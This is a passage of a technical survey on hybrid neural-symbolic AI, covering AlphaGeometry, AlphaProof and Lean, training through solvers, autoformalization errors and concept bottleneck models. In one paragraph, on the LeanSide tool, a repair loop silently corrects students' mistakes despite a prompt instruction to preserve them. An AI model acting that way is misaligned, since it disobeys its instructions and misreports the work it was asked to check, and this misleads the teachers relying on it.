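People can also do the difficult part, which is translating written rules into a form software can run. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype chatbot for a Danish Covid-19 guideline. Experts turn the guideline into a graph of rules, which they can test in a simulator before anyone uses it. The language model handles the conversation, and a rule engine determines what the guideline requires. Because the model never translates the guideline, it cannot misread it, but it can still misunderstand a citizen's answer.

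### The software leads and the network makes suggestions

Many geometry proofs depend on a point that the problem does not mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. A program that only applies geometric rules to the given facts may not find a proof. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, makes the proof easy, because triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match.

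Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, used this example to introduce AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that alternates between two modules:

1. A symbolic engine applies its rules to the known facts until it reaches the goal or finds nothing new.
2. If it has not reached the goal, a language model reads the problem and any earlier constructions, and proposes one more, such as the midpoint of BC.
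3. The engine adds the new point and starts deducing again.

The system explores many proposals in parallel. A bad proposal wastes time but does not make a proof invalid, because only the engine can add conclusions.

The engine also produced the training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting conditions and let the engine deduce whatever it could from each. For each conclusion, the program traced which conditions the proof had used. When a proof relied on points that weren't needed to state the conclusion, the team moved those points from the problem into the proof, so the model could learn when an extra construction helps. This gave about 100 million theorems with machine-generated proofs, 9% of which included extra constructions.

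The test set had 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which people had translated into the system's formal language:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique and the previous best | 10 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

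The trained network seems to account for 11 of the 25 problems AlphaGeometry solved, but later work casts doubt on how much it was needed. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a geometry engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and used it without a neural network. It solved 25 of the 30 problems by adding points at random, and 28 with simple rules such as favouring points where three or more lines meet. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. A fast engine can try so many constructions that good guesses matter less, at least on this test set, which they consider fairly easy for olympiad geometry.

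Google DeepMind improved both modules in AlphaGeometry2. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system solves 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original. Part of the gain came from a richer formal language, which can express 88% of these problems, up from 66%. The language still cannot express some kinds of problem, including three-dimensional geometry and inequalities, so neither module can help with them.

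### The software supplies the training signal

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A user states a theorem in it and builds a proof from commands called tactics. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step is valid. For example, to prove that there is a prime number larger than n, a user could start with a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. No number from 2 to n divides n! + 1 evenly, so p must be larger than n. The remaining tactics must prove this formally.

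AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, learns from Lean's feedback. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion weights, takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search tries the suggestions in Lean, which returns either a new state or an error. The search concentrates on the most promising branches. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so the shortest proofs score highest.

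Training began with about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text, followed by 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. The main phase then worked as a loop:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, which gives about 80 million formal statements.
2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each one.
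3. Lean checks the attempts.
4. The network trains on the successful ones, which improves its suggestions for the next round.

Mistakes in the translation do little harm here, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practice proving or disproving. People translated the benchmark problems, where the meaning mattered.

For very hard problems, the system also generates many variants of the problem and trains on them before trying again. On two of the benchmarks, this solved another 15% of the problems beyond those solved with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry2, it scored as many points as a silver medallist, although it took days of computation, far longer than the contestants had.

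Lean has since certified a much more important proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both results by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a version of only 76,000 lines.

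People can trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, because the kernel checks the steps. They need to check only that the theorem and its definitions match what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. This is about as easy as checking a formalisation gets, because the hypothesis takes only a few lines to state and experts have studied it for more than a century.

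### A solver inside the network

In the fourth arrangement, a network's outputs go into a solver, and the training error is calculated from the solver's answer. The earlier route-planning example works this way if the labels give only the best routes, not the travel times. Because the planner's route changes only in sudden jumps as the network's outputs change, the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and provides no training signal.

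Black-box differentiation, which Marin Vlastelica, Georg Martius and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the true gradient with one that it estimates from a second call to the solver. Let w be the list of costs from the network, y(w) the solver's cheapest solution, L the loss, and λ a positive number that the designer chooses. The surrogate gradient of the loss with respect to the costs is

−(1/λ) [y(w) − y(w + λ dL/dy)].

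The gradient dL/dy shows which parts of the solution raise the loss. Adding λ dL/dy to the costs raises the costs of those parts and lowers the costs of the missing parts. The solver then runs again, and the difference between the two solutions becomes the training signal.

Suppose a car can take either the main road or two back streets, one after the other. The network estimates 5 minutes for the main road and 3 and 4 minutes for the back streets, so w = (5, 3, 4). The planner chooses the main road, which gives y(w) = (1, 0, 0). The correct route, given by the label, is the back streets, or (0, 1, 1). If the loss counts the streets that the planner's route wrongly includes or leaves out, it is 3, and dL/dy = (1, −1, −1).

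With λ = 2, the altered costs are (7, 1, 2). The back streets now take 3 minutes in total and the main road takes 7, so the planner chooses (0, 1, 1). The surrogate gradient is

−½ [(1, 0, 0) − (0, 1, 1)] = (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the estimate for the main road and lowers the other two. For simplicity, suppose each update subtracts the whole gradient directly from the costs. (In a real system, the gradient passes back into the network's weights.)

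| | Main road | Back streets | Route chosen | Loss | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 3 + 4 = 7 | main road | 3 | 1 |
| After one update | 5.5 | 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 | main road | 3 | 0.25 |
| After two updates | 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | back streets | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows why the method works. The formula is the exact gradient of a smoothed loss. In this example, the smoothed loss is the number of minutes by which the correct route is longer than the chosen one, divided by λ. It falls with every update, while the real loss stays at 3 and then drops suddenly. If λ were below two thirds, the altered costs would still favour the main road, so the two solutions would be identical and the gradient would be zero.

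The planner can be any existing program, without changes. But training calls it twice for every example, so training is slow if each call is slow. The method also trains the network only enough to get the route right. After two updates, the estimates are 6, 2 and 3 minutes, but training never compares them with real travel times.

Marra and colleagues describe other ways to train through a solver. I-MLE also compares the solver's answers for altered costs, but it alters the costs at random. Abductive learning uses logic to revise the network's outputs until they agree with the rules and the observations, then trains the network on the revised outputs as labels.

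The same arrangement can put a calculator inside a language model. The model generates text one token at a time, and each token requires a forward pass, one run through all the model's layers. In an ordinary tool call, the model writes a request as text and receives the result as more text. A built-in calculator works within a single forward pass. Partway through the layers, a small learned component reads two numbers and an operation from the model's internal values. Fixed code computes the exact result, and another learned component passes it to the later layers. A gate can shut the calculator off when the text involves no arithmetic. *Augmented Vision-Language Models* (Davis, Sadiq and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of design middle fusion and notes that it lets symbolic steps interact with the model's internal state but often makes the architecture and training more complex.

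Florian Dietz and Dietrich Klakow described one such module, the Integrated Gated Calculator, in 2025. They added it to a Llama model, which then reached 98% to 99% accuracy on a standard arithmetic test, including multiplication. A built-in calculator saves the time it takes to write out a tool call. However, if the learned component misreads a number, the calculator will compute correctly from the wrong input, and the user has no written program to check for the mistake. Engineers would have to record the calculator's inputs to find it.

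### Why formalisation is the weak link

A solver solves the problem exactly as it is written. If the bakery program has a wrong sign, or the formula for a legal rule leaves out an exception, the software returns a correct answer to a different problem, and that answer looks as reliable as the right one.

Some of the mistakes are tiny, as in an example from *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) where a model writes "like" in one formula and "likes" in another. A person sees the same word, but the solver treats them as unrelated relations and cannot connect the facts. A model may also drop the "for all" from a general rule or add a premise that is not in the text. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists other errors that logic students also make, such as turning "if P then Q" into "if Q then P".

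The right translation isn't always clear. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that a formula is correct only relative to an agreed vocabulary, the meanings of its terms and a set of background facts. For example, "vehicle" in a traffic rule may or may not include bicycles, and a solver cannot determine which meaning is intended.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a formalisation compiles but has the wrong meaning. They asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proofs. A translation passed if it compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, and if two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both judged it faithful to the original. The best of the eight systems in the main test was an agent with search tools and access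 to Lean's error messages. It was based on GPT-5.2, which was also one of the judges. Of its translations, 87.2% compiled but only 57.7% passed. Human reviewers examined the 67 that compiled but failed and confirmed 54 as real errors, so at least 27% of the agent's translations that Lean accepted were wrong.

One of these errors concerned sets of matrices. In the textbook, a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks like a word-for-word translation, but Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity, so the formal statement is false. A reader would need to know this convention to notice the error.

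Newer models make far fewer errors of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. Their translations compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83.3% for each model. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then reviewed the 54 rejected translations more closely and found only four real errors. The true number may be higher because nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the best models now seem to have little trouble with single textbook statements. The evidence on longer and less tidy material comes mostly from older models.

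### What checks and repairs recover

The most common remedy is to return the software's error messages to the model and let it try again. This gets more formalisations to run. When Pan and colleagues did it with GPT-4 on the law school puzzles, the share that ran rose from 32.6% to 39.8%, but the accuracy of those that ran fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. Zhang and colleagues found a larger benefit when they gave GPT-5.2 Lean's feedback as its only tool. The number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number that also passed as faithful rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled but failed the faithfulness check rose too, from 9 to 76. In the runs with feedback, 82.9% of translations passed when the agent took one or two steps, but only 11.5% passed when it took 19 to 24.

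Repair can also erase the errors that the system is supposed to find. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a transpose and multiplying matrices whose sizes did not match. Lean could not compile the step, so the repair loop fixed the student's mistake, despite an instruction in the prompt to preserve it.

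Solvers also return results that can be more useful than error messages for checking whether a formalisation has the intended meaning. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) uses the full record of a solver run, which can include the verdict, the values found and the solution's objective value. If the solver reports that a timetable is impossible when the school already has one that works, the formalisation must be wrong. Duan and colleagues used a similar check for geometry, drawing each translated problem with actual coordinates and testing whether its conclusion held. Fewer than 20% of the problems that GPT-4o translated passed both the automatic translation and this check, and people had to correct the rest.

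Another option is to translate the same problem several times and combine the results. If each attempt were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a vote over 40 programs raised PAL's score on the ordinary word problems from 72.0% to 80.4%. AlphaGeometry2 used Google's Gemini model to translate each problem five times and then combine the results, which gave usable translations for 33 of 44 olympiad problems. Voting helps with random errors, but not when the model misreads an ambiguous phrase the same way every time.

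In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested a more elaborate form of repetition on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. A model turns a rule into a formula, translates the formula back into English, and turns that English into a second formula. The Z3 solver checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they are not, a model identifies which of the three translations was wrong and repairs only that one.

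Before any repair, the two formulas agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of law. After up to three rounds of repair, they agreed for 79% to 95%. The step that decides where the error lies was crucial. GPT-5.2 nearly always attributed the error to the first translation. Using Claude Opus 4.6 for that step alone raised agreement on the wildlife rules from 79% to 95%.

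Agreement between the two formulas is only indirect evidence of a correct translation. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version and the second formula will leave it out too. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that translating a formula back into ordinary language can also hide an error, so that a wrong formula appears to match the original text. When Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions, it flagged about 16% of the rules whose formulas agreed. That model is unreliable on legal text, so some of these will be false alarms.

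Some of the rules that no method could repair needed a concept that was missing from the formal vocabulary, which already had almost 200 terms. Others had nested conditions, limits that depended on another quantity, or exceptions whose meaning was reversed when they were translated back from English. Amrollahi and colleagues translated each rule separately, although laws often rely on definitions in other sections. They advise against using such formalisations in safety-critical systems unless an expert has reviewed them, even when the two formulas agree.

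## What does training each module on its own labels achieve?

Concept supervision means training a module on human labels for its own output, such as whether a dashcam image contains a red light. Most research on it concerns concept bottleneck models, an older idea that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues adapted to modern networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020).

### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

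In a concept bottleneck model, a network g turns an input x, such as an image, into a list of concept values, c = g(x). A second module f computes the answer from those values alone, y = f(c). In the dashcam system, f is the hand-written stop rule. In most concept bottleneck models, f is also learned, often as a simple weighted sum, and people specify only the concepts.

Let L_C measure errors in the concepts and L_Y errors in the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

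1. Independent training fits g by minimising L_C(g(x), c). It fits f separately by minimising L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concept labels as f's input.
2. Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y). This lets f adapt to g's mistakes.
3. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). The number λ sets how much the concept labels count. At λ = 0 this is ordinary end-to-end training.

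A small λ can leave a concept wrong even though its label is available. Suppose the dashcam image with outputs of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian" really shows a pedestrian and no red light. As calculated earlier, the answer loss for "stop" falls at a rate of 0.87 as the red-light output rises. The concept loss for that output, −ln(1 − 0.9), falls at a rate of 10 as the output falls. Training therefore lowers the output only if 10λ is greater than 0.87. With λ = 1 the output falls quickly, but with λ = 0.01 it rises further from its correct value of 0.

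### Knee X-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the three methods on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had also graded ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify the species of bird in 11,788 photographs, which covered 200 species and were labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour.

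| Training | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: wrong species | Birds: wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| End-to-end, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it raised the error on the bird task by 2 to 7 percentage points. The 9.3% in the last row comes from a simple classifier trained afterwards to predict the attributes from the end-to-end network's internal values. Training on the attribute labels from the start worked much better than trying to extract the attributes later.

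The team also gave each species its own kind of background in the training images, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The end-to-end network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each attribute, so an attribute is less tied to one background than a species is.

The design's main attraction is that a person can correct a concept while the system is in use. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change that value, and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted values with the radiologists' recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independently trained model did best, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its f had been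 trained on true concept values, like those the corrections supplied.

Replacing predicted concept values with the true ones slightly raised the error of one model, which the team had trained jointly on the knee data with λ = 0.01.

Corrections also helped on the birds, but a large gain required several of them. The results are somewhat optimistic, for two reasons. Koh and colleagues had cleaned the attribute labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. The simulated expert also never made a mistake.

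### How concept values can carry the answer

Later work changed how researchers read these results, because a network can get every concept right and still pass other information through the concept values. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a driving model has only one concept, "red light", but the car must also stop for fallen trees. After joint training, it might behave like this:

| Image | Share of images | True "red light" value | Network's output | Correct action |
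|---|---|---|---|---|
| red light | 25% | 1 | 0.9 | stop |
| fallen tree, no light | 25% | 0 | 0.3 | stop |
| clear road | 50% | 0 | 0.1 | go |

If f has learned to stop whenever the output is above 0.2, every action is correct. Every concept is also correct, because 0.3 and 0.1 both round to "no red light". But the car stops for the tree because the output is 0.3 rather than 0.1, a difference no user would read as a tree. If someone accurately corrects the 0.3 to 0, the car drives into the tree.

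Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a score for this, called concepts-task leakage (CTL). For a predicted concept ĉ with true value c, it is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, and I is the number of bits that a concept value reveals about it. In the example, the answer is "stop" for half the images, so H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept determines the answer for the 25% of images with a red light. The answer is "stop" for one in three of the remaining images, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty for those images. The average across all images is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the true concept reveals 0.31 bits. The network's output reveals the full 1 bit, which gives a CTL of 0.69. A companion score, interconcept leakage (ICL), measures how much more two predicted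 concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

Leakage can also have causes other than a missing concept. Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task with the same logic as the stop rule, where the answer is yes if either or both of two concepts are present. With λ = 0.01, the models' values for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than the concept itself. On another task, they compared two models that could not be distinguished by ordinary accuracy figures, since both got 100% of the concepts and 100% of the answers right. Replacing all the concept values with true ones did not harm the first model, but lowered the second's accuracy by 67 percentage points. Leakage of this kind probably also explains why the knee model got worse when Koh and colleagues corrected it.

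The team identified four causes:

- **Weak concept supervision.** Raising λ reduces leakage, although in models that pass on probabilities it levels off above zero.
- **Too much room in the concept values.** A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, but a probability can hold much more. Concept embedding models, a popular variant, give each concept a whole list of numbers. On the birds, their accuracy stays about the same with 90% of the concepts removed.
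- **Missing concepts.** Removing some of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **An f that is too simple.** When f was a weighted sum and the true relationship was not, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons, because the concept values took over part of the calculation.

Parisini and colleagues therefore recommend training f alone on the true concept labels before building the full model. If even a complex f cannot reach acceptable accuracy, the concepts do not contain enough information for the task, and more concept supervision will not help.

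### Remedies, and an argument for leaving some leakage in

The simplest remedy is to train g and f independently and round each concept to 0 or 1 before f sees it. This removes the leak in the driving example, but the car then overlooks every fallen tree and its accuracy drops to 75%. Real datasets show the same trade-off. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six concept bottleneck models and found almost no leakage in the three that use rounded values. On the birds, the rounded models named the right species 72% to 73% of the time, compared with 73% for an ordinary network. But on PartImageNet, which has 40 concepts for 158 classes, the rounded models were right only 9% to 10% of the time, compared with 71% to 75% for the others. A classifier that received the true concept labels reached only about 12%, so most of the other models' accuracy must have come from information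 that the concept names do not describe.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc fix and uses a more general standard from information theory, that a representation should hold everything about its concept and nothing else. Alshami and colleagues tested six models, including one built on this idea. It named 74% of the birds correctly, the best result of the six, but its concept accuracy was 72%, compared with 95% or 96% for the others.

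*Concept Flow Models* (2026) replaces the single list of concepts with a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. This makes leakage harder but does not rule it out. If a network describes an image with d numbers, a single list of roughly d randomly chosen concepts is enough to preserve the classes, whatever the concepts are named. A tree with m decision points needs about m times as many random concepts to do the same.

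Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL scores between 0.05 and 0.11 for three designs and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth scores near zero because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concepts don't have to carry extra information. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested another information-based measure, mostly on synthetic data, and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

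Few real tasks come with a complete list of concepts, and a strict bottleneck loses accuracy when some are missing. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage can be benign if the extra information stays separate from what each concept contributes, so that corrections to concepts still work. It proposes adding a training loss that measures the error in the answer when every concept is set to its true value.

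But users rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some can do harm. Suppose the dashcam network has confused its two concepts and reports a red light and no pedestrian when there is a pedestrian and no red light. The car correctly stops. If a user removes the false red light but doesn't add the missing pedestrian, the car goes. This can happen even when the rule is correct and there is no leakage.

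Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how common such harm is in models that have an extra channel beside their concepts. They used the bird photographs with 80 different selections of 50 attributes, and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With the added loss from *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, correcting all 50 attributes improved the average result. Even so, 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the average loss was higher than with no corrections. The team then added a penalty equal to

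max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it),

averaged over randomly chosen corrections. This reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was frequent but small. The worst increase in loss along an order averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. Harm was more common when the chosen attributes left more of the task unexplained.

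Training on labels also does not guarantee that a concept responds to the right part of an image. Alshami and colleagues took bird models with about 96% concept accuracy and tested them on synthetic pictures in which one attribute had been swapped for another. Most of the models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases. They had apparently memorised which attributes go with each species, which is an easy way to score well when every bird of a species has the same labels, as in the work of Koh and colleagues.

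### Neural module networks

Concept bottlenecks have one layer of concepts. A neural module network has several steps, and each step is a small learned module with a job of its own. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program could be

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In a program that counts black dogs, the find module should locate the dogs, filter should keep the black ones, and count should count them. Because the program is readable, researchers had often treated it as an explanation of the answer. That is justified only if each module does the job in its name. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) called this property module-wise faithfulness and were the first to measure it, in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*.

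Their image task was NLVR2, in which a system decides whether a sentence about two photographs is true. The team supplied the correct program for each sentence, so any errors had to come from the modules. An object detector proposed boxes around objects, and each module gave every box a probability. For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. The team compared the modules' selections with these boxes using F1, which combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that were selected. The detector's boxes limited the best possible score to 0.89.

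| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible count module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count module that adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted count module | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted, context removed | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted, modules pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted, context removed and modules pretrained | 68.7% | 0.47 |

When trained only on true-or-false answers, the first module network was almost as accurate as one without modules, but its intermediate steps were nearly meaningless. Its count module had access to the visual features of each box, so it could find and filter objects by itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, but the count module still returned the correct number, three.

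Restricting the count module helped without any new labels. The simplest version adds up the probabilities from the previous module, so the total is right only if the find and filter modules have produced correct outputs. However, it counts overlapping boxes twice, and 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to a count of one even if no object is there. The restricted version in the table has fewer than 300 weights. It merges overlapping boxes and ignores unlikely ones, and like the simplest version, it has no access to the visual features.

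The labels for pretraining came from another dataset, which has questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and marks the objects in each image. The find and filter modules trained on those marks before the whole network trained on NLVR2. Removing context dealt with a different problem. Modern language networks represent each word using the words around it, so the representation of "car" in "red car" already contains some information about "red". The find module may then look for red cars directly, leaving nothing for filter to do. In one case, find could not locate any llamas, apparently because it was searching for llamas that were eating. The team fixed this by hiding the words that a module was not supposed to use.

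Together, these changes raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 68.7%. The modules were still far from reliable, especially for rare objects. The average score was 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

The text version answered questions about written passages. Its faithfulness score measured how far the modules' outputs were from the text that people had marked, so lower is better. Simple heuristics automatically produced extra labels for the modules that find numbers and dates. Training on these labels improved faithfulness from 11.2 to 6.5 and raised the answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7 F1. In a version trained without example programs, adding a module that could answer directly from the passage raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened faithfulness from 6.9 to 9.5.

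Subramanian and colleagues then tested whether more faithful modules generalize better to new kinds of questions. In the text test, they trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than", with correct programs supplied throughout. Module labels raised F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. The image tests used longer programs, more filters, or combinations of modules that had not occurred together in training. On these tests, the more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. One possible reason is that even the best image modules were wrong too often for their outputs to be useful in new combinations.

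### What the labels cost

Concept labels require more annotation. In the knee task, a radiologist must give eleven ratings for each X-ray instead of one. Koh and colleagues found that a sequentially trained bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match an end-to-end network trained on all of them. If the end-to-end network needs 1,000 X-rays with one rating each, the bottleneck model would therefore need 250 X-rays but 2,750 ratings. This trade is worthwhile when X-rays are harder to obtain than radiologists' time, for example because each new X-ray requires another patient.

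A simple case shows when concept labels should reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose all the relationships are linear, the input has d numbers, there are k concepts, and the labels for concepts and answers contain random noise with variances σ_C² and σ_Y². With many training examples, Koh and colleagues show that the avoidable error of an independently trained bottleneck, divided by that of an end-to-end model, is at most

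[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers and answers four times as noisy as the concept labels, this ratio is 0.21, so the bottleneck has about a fifth of the avoidable error. If the concept labels are instead four times as noisy as the answers, the ratio is 0.80 and the bottleneck loses most of its advantage. Cheap but unreliable concept labels may therefore help little.

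### Foundation models as annotators

Many researchers now get concept labels from foundation models instead of labeling by hand. In a label-free concept bottleneck model, a language model lists concepts that should help tell the classes apart. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, then scores how well each image matches each concept. The concept network learns to reproduce those scores, and f learns to predict the answer from them. Marra and colleagues warn that the result may inherit mismatches of meaning from the pretrained models.

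In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones on three datasets. Each cell below gives precision, the share of the model's labels that were right, followed by recall, the share of the true labels that the model found.

| Source of labels | Birds | Celebrity faces | Computer-drawn shapes |
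|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53%, 58% | 58%, 65% | 32%, 30% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 97%, 90% | 56%, 54% | 18%, 64% |
| LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images | 92%, 66% | 69%, 67% | 13%, 13% |

The poor results on shapes are surprising because concepts such as colour are basic. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data.

Poor concepts often did not hurt the final answers. On the celebrity photographs, the task was to predict the recorded gender from 39 other attributes. The label-free model scored 0.99 and a model with human concept labels scored 0.95, but their concept accuracy scores were 0.41 and 0.75. Which model leaked more depended on the dataset. By Debole and colleagues' own measure, the label-free model leaked far more on the shapes (0.64 compared with 0.18) and less on the birds (0.01 compared with 0.10).

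*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) used a more direct test, retraining a model with shuffled concepts. If a model's answers depend on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance. The label-free model leaked strongly because its f could recover the class from the exact concept values. Debole and colleagues tested small models that are now several years old and expected larger ones to label better. But better labels would not stop this kind of leak as long as f receives continuous values.

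*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model trained only on answers, without any concept labels, can fit its training data perfectly while learning both the wrong concepts and the wrong f.

### Foundation models as ready-made modules

A foundation model can also replace the trained module. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) prompted models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o to extract symbols from an input, then passed the symbols to an ordinary program. They compared this with Scallop and ISED, which train networks through a program using only the final answers as labels.

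The trained networks were more accurate than the prompted models at adding handwritten digits (by 11 percentage points), evaluating handwritten arithmetic (by 25) and identifying plants from their leaves (by 31). The prompted models were better at answering questions about scenes of simple objects (by 15) and working out family relationships from text (by 39). The trained networks' lead shrank as the prompted models got larger, so current models would probably do better.

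Stein and colleagues argue that part of the trained networks' lead came from memorising the datasets. One handwritten digit looked like a 1 but was labelled 2, and only the trained network predicted 2. When the team added 3% random noise to the images, accuracy on handwritten arithmetic fell by 21 points for the trained networks and by 6 for the prompted model.

On the questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted model did not, Scallop's intermediate symbols were correct 0% of the time for family relationships, 14% for the scenes and 16% for the leaves. None of Scallop's networks had trained on labels for those symbols, so the comparison does not show how a prompted model would perform against modules that had.

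Such labels may be impossible to get for some concepts. Stein and colleagues asked people to check Scallop's descriptions of the leaves. Most disagreed with its descriptions of the leaf's edge and shape, even when those descriptions had led to the right species. They hardly agreed with one another about texture, so paying annotators would not have produced reliable texture labels from these photographs.

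## Do the learned symbols mean what their names say?

Developers usually train hybrid systems on final answers alone, so they never compare an output named "red light" with the actual traffic light during training. A network can therefore answer every training question correctly even when its concepts don't match their names. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

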